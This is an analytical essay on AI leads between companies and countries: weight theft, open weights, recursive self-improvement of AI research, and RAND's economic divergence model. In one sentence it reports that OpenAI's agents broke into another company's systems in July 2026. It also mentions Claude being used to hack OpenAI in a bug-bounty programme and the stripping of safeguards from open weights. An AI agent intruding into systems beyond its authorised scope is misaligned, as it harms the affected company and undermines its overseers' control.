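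AI is also making attackers more capable. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, as Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, and getting into a company's systems does not necessarily give access to its weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources and calls for a national effort to reach the highest security level.

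Better security would slow the leader down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protecting methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, and that some of these measures could take years to prepare. AI Futures Project thinks many researchers would quit if their employer moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

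The added security might still be worth the slower research. In the table above, a theft every six months shortens the leader's average lead by eight months. Security that slowed its research by a tenth would set it back a little over a month each year, so if the measures worked, the leader would be better off for several years.

### Weights that anyone can download

Model weights can spread without theft because some developers release them openly. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 and later Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone can now download a model that scores higher than Claude Fable 5.

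Open release matters most for the leader's position against countries other than its main rival. Brazil or Turkey can download a model that is a few months old without having a frontier developer or a spy service. To overpower every other country, the leader would have to be well ahead of the best downloadable model and also ahead of China. But open release gives a country only what developers are willing to publish, whereas theft can give it the leader's newest model.

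A country that gets a model's weights for free still needs chips to run the model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire notes that Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop and has to run on AI chips in data centres. American companies make almost all of those chips. Moonshot, K3's developer, charged $3 per million tokens, which is more than some versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models cost. A country with few chips can therefore use K3 for a handful of important tasks, but not throughout its economy.

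McGuire is more worried about misuse, because anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards. He thinks the danger could become significant once open-weight models can hack companies on their own, as Claude Mythos can.

Developers have commercial reasons for giving away expensive models. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that publishing Meta's Llama models did not undercut its revenue, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to them. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends the essay as one of the clearest explanations of why a company would release its models. A developer whose model is second best may also gain more from wide use than from sales. Businesses can adapt an open model to their own work, and those that would not send their data to a Chinese company can run a Chinese model on their own servers.

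The reasons for releasing weights openly get weaker as a model improves. If a model is good enough to sell at a high price, publishing its weights lets every cloud company sell it too, and the developer still has to pay for the next training run. That may be why Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Safety is another reason to keep weights closed. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

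Governments could also restrict open models. In July 2026, the American administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, though McGuire said nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights in general. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. Lambert still expects a clash over the most capable open models, and possibly a ban. An American ban would not remove copies already downloaded elsewhere, but it could make developers more reluctant to publish their next models.

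If Moonshot and its Chinese competitors stopped publishing their best models, China would be about as close to the United States as before, and most other countries would fall further behind both. A company or government that thought its model could give it power over others would have a strong reason not to publish it. Open release is therefore a good explanation of why leads over the rest of the world have been short so far, but it can't be relied on to keep them short.

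## Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead

Copying, theft and open releases have kept leads short while people did most of the AI research. Proponents of the third premise expect leads to grow once AI takes over that research. By late 2026, AI had very probably sped up research at the leading American companies, but the gap between published models had not grown.

### How the loop works

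A developer might have enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model that does an AI researcher's whole job. The copies would think of new training methods, write the code, run experiments and keep whatever works. If their discoveries halved the computation needed to run such a model, the same chips could run 20,000 copies, which would look for the next improvement. The developer could also use the discoveries to train a more capable model, so that each copy does better research. This process, called the software feedback loop, needs no new chips, so it could run much faster than anyone can build data centres.

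Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so more researchers don't guarantee faster progress. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. When AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If r is greater than 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing unless the developer adds chips.

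For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the next three take about four, three and two months. If r is 0.5, the second takes a year and the third two years. (These figures assume that twice as many researchers solve problems of a given difficulty twice as fast.)

### How six months becomes a larger gap

If a leader and a follower are six months apart and effective compute grows 12-fold a year for both, the leader has about 3.5 times as much. Suppose AI then doubles the leader's pace. Over the next six months the leader grows 12-fold while the follower grows only 3.5-fold, which leaves the leader with 12 times as much effective compute. The follower then reaches the level at which the leader sped up, and its own pace doubles too. The lag is still six months, but both now make as much progress in six months as they used to make in a year.

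If the loop of AI improving AI keeps accelerating, the gap between the leader and the follower keeps growing. In the table below, the leader automates its research at month 0, and the follower does so six months later, starting from the same level of software. Both have the same fixed number of chips, and each takes six months to double its software level the first time.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's software advantage if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 2 |
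|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 18 | 1.3 times | 2 times | 12 times |

The follower is six months behind throughout, so measuring the lead in months would not show the difference between the columns. With r at 2, a follower who started only two months after the leader would be behind by a factor of more than three at month 18.

The same formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months, which is impossible, so r must fall at some point. A follower could then catch up while the leader was stuck near the limit on efficiency, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

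### The case for an explosion

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that AI progress could keep accelerating if AI systems do the research that improves AI. The paper cites the rate at which research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past as evidence that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

Eth and Davidson consider two other obstacles. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They reply that better algorithms also make training and experiments more efficient. If efficiency doubled, for instance, a developer could train an equally good model in six weeks instead of three months. If it used the gain to train a better model, though, the run would still take three months.

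A later paper by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models how far the loop might go. The result depends on the initial speed-up, on r, on how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel, and on how far software is from its limits. They guess that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. At 12-fold a year, three years of progress is a factor of about 1,700. If the leader made that progress at an even pace over a year, a six-month lead would be worth a factor of about 42.

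These odds are the authors' judgement, and much of the disagreement is about r. The economists Whitfill and Wu, who have studied the loop, call the evidence on r imperfect and mixed.

### Whether research runs short of chips

A developer in the loop gets more and more AI researchers but no more chips on which to test their ideas. If most ideas need a large experiment, the extra researchers will soon be waiting in a queue. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed at which algorithms improve as

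speed = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour, human and AI together. F combines the two inputs, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how much harder or easier ideas get as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work.

Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, they can do so only up to a point, after which more researchers hardly help. If σ is zero, research needs labour and compute in a fixed ratio.

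| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for runaway growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

If ideas get harder to find and σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when r > 1, where r = λ / (1 − φ). Setting λ to 1 and φ to 0.5 gives an r of 2, as in the last column of the earlier table. But if σ is 1 and compute matters as much as labour, λ is effectively halved, so λ + φ falls from 1.5 to exactly 1 and the loop no longer accelerates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the returns to research labour to a third and puts them below the threshold. If σ is below 1, the loop can run away only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers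 could then have caused an explosion without AI.

The estimate of σ comes from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then counted compute differently. Realistic tests of new ideas take more compute as frontier models grow, so they measured how many experiments a company could run at close to the frontier's size. Each of these experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, even though computation had become cheaper. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, which the theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the same data, an explosion is therefore possible in the first version of the model but practically ruled out in this one.

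There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That fixes the ratio from which they calculate the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Final training took a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than this assumption implies, according to Denain and Wu's figures. The first estimate is also doubtful, because adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the answer completely, when it should have made no difference if the first model were right.

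The disagreement is about how large experiments have to be. If researchers must test ideas in models close to the frontier's size, better algorithms don't let them run more tests, because the frontier model grows too. If small tests are enough, each gain in efficiency lets them run more. Some methods show their value only in large models, which suggests that large tests are needed. But AI systems that are good at research may be better than people at predicting results in large models from small tests, and Whitfill and Wu's conditions don't account for this possibility.

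OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. In August 2026, the company restricted where they could run Astra, one of its strongest models, and within a week the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), work on other models made up for about 85% of the decline. But AI companies are normally short of chips, and a shortage doesn't indicate how much each additional experiment is worth.

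Besides experiments, the loop needs chips to run AI researchers and train new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that compute for these uses can run short too.

### Why a bottleneck also helps the leader

A shortage of experiment compute would slow everyone's AI research, but the follower's more. Suppose the follower has as many researchers as the leader, human and AI, perhaps because its models need little compute to run, but only a tenth of the experiment compute. If researchers and experiment compute have equal weight, the follower's research effort is 46% of the leader's when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2.58. It is 32% when σ is 1 and 10% when σ is zero.

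A compute bottleneck in AI research makes an explosive lead less likely and a lasting one more likely. A follower with few chips could otherwise do a great deal with a good model and clever researchers, but under the bottleneck neither would help much, and the leader could stay ahead for as long as it had more chips. Someone who thinks that chips decide everything therefore can't easily also expect software alone to produce explosive progress.

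### What OpenAI's agents can do

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. They still needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

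In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference.

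Finishing 46% of such tasks doesn't make AI progress 46% faster. Suppose research consisted entirely of these tasks, the agents' successes took up no human time, and people did the rest as slowly as before. Each researcher would then get through 1.85 times as much work. Greater output per researcher translates into a smaller gain in software, because the experiments still need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

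software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, 1.85 times the labour makes software progress 1.4 times as fast. But software is only one source of better AI. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms would improve threefold a year without the extra labour, adding that labour makes total progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

This calculation could be too pessimistic, since agents also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or too optimistic, since people have to assign the tasks and check the results. But in any calculation of this kind, a large gain in labour produces a smaller gain in progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that even staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

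As agents speed up some research tasks, the tasks they can't do increasingly limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that research tasks complement one another and that only people can do some of them. A cheaper AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, while a more capable one also reduces the number of tasks that need people. At OpenAI, people still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

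### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tried to directly measure a company's overall progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

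The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on this version rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

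METR had much better access than outsiders usually get, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take some of the conclusions on trust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for the pace of overall progress to have doubled. If experiment compute matters about as much as labour, that takes roughly four to nine times the labour. Faster progress has also made ideas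 harder to find more quickly, so Cotra's final guess is about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

A tenfold speed-up is far above the 1.85-fold speed-up that OpenAI's task figures would suggest, even allowing for differences between the companies. Anthropic's code output doesn't settle how large the speed-up is. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, but the inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

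Tadepalli argues that extra compute for experiments also explains part of the acceleration. A company has a strong reason to buy more of it when its researchers suddenly have more ideas and write code faster. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out compute used for experiments. Tadepalli's argument seems plausible, and if it's right, Anthropic's acceleration is harder to copy for a company that can't buy the chips.

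Doubling the pace once also doesn't establish that r is above 1. A company that automates part of its research will speed up even if the loop then peters out. A pace that kept rising without faster growth in compute would be evidence of a runaway loop. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was more sceptical in September, before METR's assessment came out. He said the companies' published figures were not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, in a conversation published as *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026). METR's work makes a large speed-up more credible, but nobody has yet measured r well enough to know whether the speed-up will continue.

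### Whether followers get the same loop

Followers can also build research agents, using their own models or open-weight ones, and will reach each level of automation some months after the leader. The agents of a follower three months behind OpenAI would complete roughly 36% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, assuming that the follower used them as well as OpenAI uses its own and that OpenAI's completion rate rose steadily from March to October.

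The gaps between published models give this reply some support. Suppose a follower was four months behind Anthropic in October 2025 and kept its old pace while Anthropic moved twice as fast. A year later, the follower would match models Anthropic had built eight months earlier. In fact, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public model in early December 2026. Followers may have sped up too, or the estimate of Anthropic's pace may be too high.

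The lead may also have grown where outsiders can't see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but that the acceleration is clear once internal models are included. A follower who trains on the answers of public models, or downloads open weights, gets little of the progress made in internal models.

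The reply fails if the leader keeps its best model for AI research to itself for long enough. If each model quickly helps build a better one, the leader could gain more from using its model to build the next than it would lose in sales. Followers would then have to develop an equally good model themselves or steal one.

The reply also fails if followers have the model but too few chips to run many copies of it and test the copies' ideas. Epoch AI expects the capability gap to widen within a few years, even if the compute gap stays the same, because frontier companies can run more of the best AIs. In April 2026 it thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. METR's findings suggest that the effect has grown since then, at least at Anthropic.

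If a follower has enough chips and an equally good model, its prospects depend mostly on r. A six-month delay matters less over time if r is below 1, but if r is well above 1, the follower can do everything the leader did, six months later, and still fall further behind. The leader might even be able to use the results of every paper the follower publishes before the follower does.

A fast loop also means that the leader loses more progress when it stops. If research is going twice as fast as before, stopping it completely for two weeks loses a month of progress at the old pace. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely, and that it will slow down or stop if the risk is unacceptable. A follower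 who took fewer precautions could catch up during such pauses if it had the chips to keep its own loop going.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar numbers of chips and both already use AI heavily in their research, so neither is likely to leave the other far behind by automating AI research unless r is well above 1 or one of them pauses for a long time. A Chinese developer with a tenth of their compute can probably automate its research within a year of them, but it will have fewer AI researchers and run fewer experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, better models won't make up for running fewer of them.

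## A model of when a lead grows and when it fades

A lead in AI can grow through the wider economy as well as through AI research. A country that uses better AI throughout its economy learns more about making AI work, earns more and can buy more chips. Meanwhile, other countries narrow the lead by copying what it has done. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, combines these forces in one model. In the model, whether a lead grows or fades depends mostly on whether better technology helps its owner improve faster than rivals can copy, and nobody has measured whether it does.

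The usual precedent for a lead that grew is the Industrial Revolution, which left the countries that industrialised first far richer than the rest. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will have the same effect, but it mainly compares how much countries invest in AI and use it today. Sytsma tries to work out what would happen next.

In Sytsma's terms, a country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps widening by itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing, so a small lead can qualify and a large but shrinking one doesn't. Such an advantage doesn't mean that the leader can make other countries obey.

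### Three gaps and what moves them

Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, with three gaps between them. The technology gap (Δx) is the difference in how productive labour is, whether people or AIs supply it. The deployment gap (Δz) is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap (Δh) is the difference in how much AI each economy's chips and data centres can run. These gaps can move separately. For example, Sytsma notes that DeepSeek's efficiency gains narrowed the gap in models but did not close the gap in infrastructure.

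Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the two sides are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 1.39 means four times as much. So when a gap doubles from 0.69 to 1.39, a twofold lead becomes a fourfold one. The gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

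change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

Here Δy is the gap in income per person. (φ and λ have nothing to do with the same letters in Whitfill and Wu's model.)

In the technology equation, λx is the rate at which the gap grows or shrinks by itself. It is negative if rivals copy the leader faster than the leader can use its better technology to pull away. A value of −0.14, for example, halves the gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows by itself, as it would if the software feedback loop helped the leader more than copying helped the follower. The β term stands for learning by doing. Using AI widely produces data and experience that help improve it, but only AI that runs on chips can provide them, so this term depends on the smaller of the two gaps.

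In the deployment equation, ρ measures how strongly better technology increases AI use by making AI cheaper and more reliable. λz is negative because the follower adopts AI too. If the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, the leader is short of chips, and the τ term represents how this limits its deployment. In the hardware equation, μ measures how much a richer country adds to its chips and data centres, and λh measures how fast the follower catches up by building its own.

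The remaining terms, φ, ξ and ψ, are the leader's initial advantages. They last between three months and two years, then fade. After that, the gaps depend only on the feedbacks.

Income also depends on how quickly investment responds to productivity. Suppose the leader has technology twice as good as the follower's and twice the effective labour. If investment adjusts immediately, the leader's income per person is four times the follower's. If it adjusts slowly, the ratio starts at about 2.6 and approaches four as the leader builds more factories and equipment.

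| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | growth or decay of the technology gap by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | decay of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | decay of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | effect of higher income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
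| τ | strength of the brake when chips are short | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Sytsma based some of these ranges on history, for instance taking λz from the spread of smartphones and λh from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. There is no precedent for β and ρ, so Sytsma allowed anything from no effect to a very strong one.

### When the gaps grow

After the initial advantages have faded, the leader still pulls away if any of these conditions holds:

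1. λx is above zero.
2. Chips are plentiful and βρ is greater than λxλz.
3. Chips are scarce and βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ).

(The last condition assumes that investment adjusts quickly. The version for slow investment is more complicated but follows the same logic.)

When chips are plentiful, better technology leads to wider use, which in turn leads to better technology. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It can widen a lead even when λx is negative, provided that it works faster than the follower copies and adopts the technology.

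In this example, λx and λz are both −0.2, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, less than the 0.04 that divergence requires. The loop slows the decay but doesn't stop it, and the gaps halve in about seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps double in about seven years. A leader that starts with four times the follower's income, with half of the gap from technology and half from deployment, would have twice the follower's income after seven years in the first case and 16 times in the second. After 14 years, the ratios would be 1.4 and more than 250.

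The same feedback adds much less to a small lead. With β and ρ at 0.3, a leader who starts only 10% richer is about twice as rich after 20 years.

### Scarce chips as a brake and as a moat

A shortage of chips may help the follower, because the leader can't deploy all the AI it would like to. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, all three gaps decay at 15% a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The leader's advantage would then double roughly every five years if chips were plentiful, but when they are scarce it shrinks slowly, taking about 30 years to halve.

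But a richer country can overcome a shortage by spending some of its extra income on chips. It then runs more AI, learns from that how to improve its technology, and earns still more. The follower faces the same shortage with less money. If this loop is strong enough, the shortage protects the leader, and the lead can grow even though technology spreads fairly freely.

How much the leader invests therefore matters a great deal. RAND treats a μ of 0.003 as corresponding to spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% of GDP, and 0.1 to spending of 10%, as in a wartime mobilisation. If λx and λh are both −0.2, the moat requires the following:

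| Spending on AI infrastructure | Learning from deployment (β) needed for the gap to grow |
|---|---|
| 0.3% of GDP | over 13 |
| 1% of GDP | over 3.8 |
| 3% of GDP | over 1.1 |
| 10% of GDP | over 0.2 |

Sytsma's simulations don't go beyond a β of 1, which would already be very high. At that value, a country that used twice as much AI as its rival would gain a further twofold advantage in technology every year from the experience alone. AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 1% of the world's output, or about 3% of America's if all of it took place there. At these rates of decay, the moat would need either much heavier investment or very strong learning. It would need less of both if technology and hardware spread more slowly.

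The word "moat" also slightly overstates the effect of scarce chips. In Sytsma's equations, a shortage never makes the gap grow faster in the long run than it would with plentiful chips, because it can only limit the leader's advantage in deployment, though that limit is sometimes not enough to save the follower.

The equations also leave out one of the main uses of chips. Sytsma sets the direct effect of hardware on technology to zero for simplicity, so a country in the model can't use extra chips to run more experiments or train larger models. Extra chips help only by allowing more AI to work in the economy. The model therefore probably understates the value of a compute lead, especially if experiments are the bottleneck in AI research.

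### What happened in 4,000 simulated races

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times, each time drawing values at random from the ranges above. The runs also differed in the length of the leader's head start and in whether investment adjusted quickly or slowly. Here are the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
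|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start hardly changed the share of leads that faded, which stayed between 20% and 24%. In this model, the feedbacks determine whether a lead lasts, and the head start only sets the size of the initial gap. If that is right, a few extra months from export controls would make a growing lead larger but would not stop a fading one from shrinking.

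A country that started level with its rival would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to open a hundredfold gap in income. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the rival would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that spending.

Of the 2,024 runs that got this far, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Reinvestment in scarce chips drove 80 of the rest, and the development flywheel drove the other two. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years where technology reinforced itself and about 14.5 years where it did not. With self-reinforcing technology, it sometimes took only three years.

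In the simulations, reinvestment in chips rarely produced a hundredfold gap by itself because the leader tended to run out of chips. With the ranges Sytsma used, βρ is greater than λxλz in about 86% of the draws in which λx is negative, yet more than half of the runs with a negative λx ended in convergence. These figures imply that a shortage of chips kept the follower from being left behind in roughly 600 runs, while reinvestment in chips produced a hundredfold gap in only 80.

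### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma also tested policies that the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich. Denial slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of chips. Containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

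| Policy | Technology reinforces itself (λx > 0) | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The low figures for self-reinforcing technology depend heavily on how large an effect Sytsma assumed the policies would have. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. Positive values of λx run up to 0.5, so this turns only about 12% of them negative. The same calculation gives 8% for medium denial and 4% for weak denial, and all three figures are close to the simulated results. The simulations therefore show that a policy with a small effect on self-reinforcing technology usually fails, not that the technology is nearly impossible to stop. Nobody knows how large an effect a real policy would have.

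It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's supply of chips. Leaders usually impose export controls on followers, as the United States has done to China. The 93% figure applies to the reverse case, in which China would restrict America's supply, so it is not evidence that American controls work.

RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well there over a range of early starting points, while going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate.

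### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Between 39% and 62% of the runs reached a hundredfold gap, but these shares depend on the range chosen for λx and aren't estimates of the real chance. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was above zero in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and in those runs the technology gap reinforced itself from the start.

About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the others. A 20% chance that λx is positive therefore implies about a 20% chance of a hundredfold gap, and a 50% chance implies about 42%. These figures still depend on the ranges for β, ρ and the other parameters, but they show that most of the disagreement is about λx.

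The upper limit of 0.5 has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much faster software might improve if AI did the research. Software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automation makes this four times as fast, which adds three times the current rate, that half of the progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. Multiplying 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives 0.53. But 0.53 is the speed at which the leader would pull away, while λx is that speed divided by the size of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good.

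At the other end, the range may exclude copying as fast as that seen so far. With λx at −0.3, an advantage takes more than two years to halve, whereas DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 after 130 days. The range is defensible because Sytsma's technology gap covers the whole economy, and new ways of running factories or hospitals spread more slowly than AI models do. But if half of any technological advantage disappeared in about four months, λx would be around −2. With λz at −0.2, 23% of draws would then meet the flywheel condition, compared with 77% when λx is −0.3.

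"Divergent" also includes some very small leads. The runs in which the lead grew without reaching a hundredfold made up 28% of the total, and on average they ended with the leader only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. These leads were still growing after 20 years, but that is a long time to assume constant feedbacks in a technology that changes every few months. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster when it was further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would eventually stop growing at some very large gap.

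The simulated leader never starts behind in any of the three gaps. In a real rivalry, one country could be ahead in technology and the other in deployment. Sytsma suggests that China could gain an advantage through large-scale deployment without having the best models. If the two leads were equally large, they would cancel out. In the earlier example with β and ρ at 0.3, both leads would halve in less than a year and a half, and neither country would pull away.

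Another assumption is that AI can replace people in any job. Suppose the leader has ten AI workers per person and the follower has one, each as productive as a human. Counting the people too, the leader has 11 workers per person and the follower has two, a ratio of 5.5. RAND's appendix shows that a decisive economic advantage is still possible if AI is an imperfect substitute for people. But if AI and people are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.8 under the appendix's formula, and the leader could not raise it above two by adding more AI. The leader could then pull far ahead only through better technology.

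Sytsma also leaves out alliances, third countries, war and the possibility that people lose control of their AI. Most of these omissions make the model more favourable to the leader. For example, other countries could side with the follower, and an AI that nobody controls would not give anyone an advantage.

### A lead that neither grows nor fades

The measured lead of American AI models over Chinese ones has gone up and down since 2023 without a clear trend, which fits neither of the outcomes that Sytsma's model predicts. A different model more easily explains how a lead can stay roughly the same.

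Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that makes progress both by copying the leader and by doing its own research. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. If both sides' own research runs at a constant speed, the gap settles at

gap = (ν − a) / δ

where ν is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. As long as the leader does research faster than the follower does, it stays ahead. The follower keeps pace by copying but can't overtake, because there is nothing left to copy once it draws level.

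This fits a leader with more chips, because its larger stock of compute keeps ν above a. The lead then lasts as long as the compute advantage does. Sytsma's equations can also produce a steady lead, but only if the leader's initial advantages never fade. With λx at −0.2, no learning from deployment and a permanent φ of 0.2, the leader's technology would stay 2.7 times as good as the follower's. In the simulations, the initial advantages start to fade after two years at most, whereas America's advantage in chips has already lasted longer.

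Gan's numbers come from an AI Futures Project scenario in which the follower trails by six months and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To fit that scenario, the model needs copying to close 10.6% of the gap each month, more than four times the fastest diffusion rate in Sytsma's runs. At that rate, copying initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. The follower needs 12 months instead of six because copying slows as the gap closes, so the last part of the catch-up depends mostly on its own slower research.

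In this scenario, Gan represents better protection of methods by halving the rate of copying, which adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and restrictions on hardware by halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which adds 1.3 months. The comparison somewhat favors protecting methods, because the follower keeps the research capacity it already has. Slowing either the follower's own research or its copying by a tenth would add about 0.6 months.

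### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

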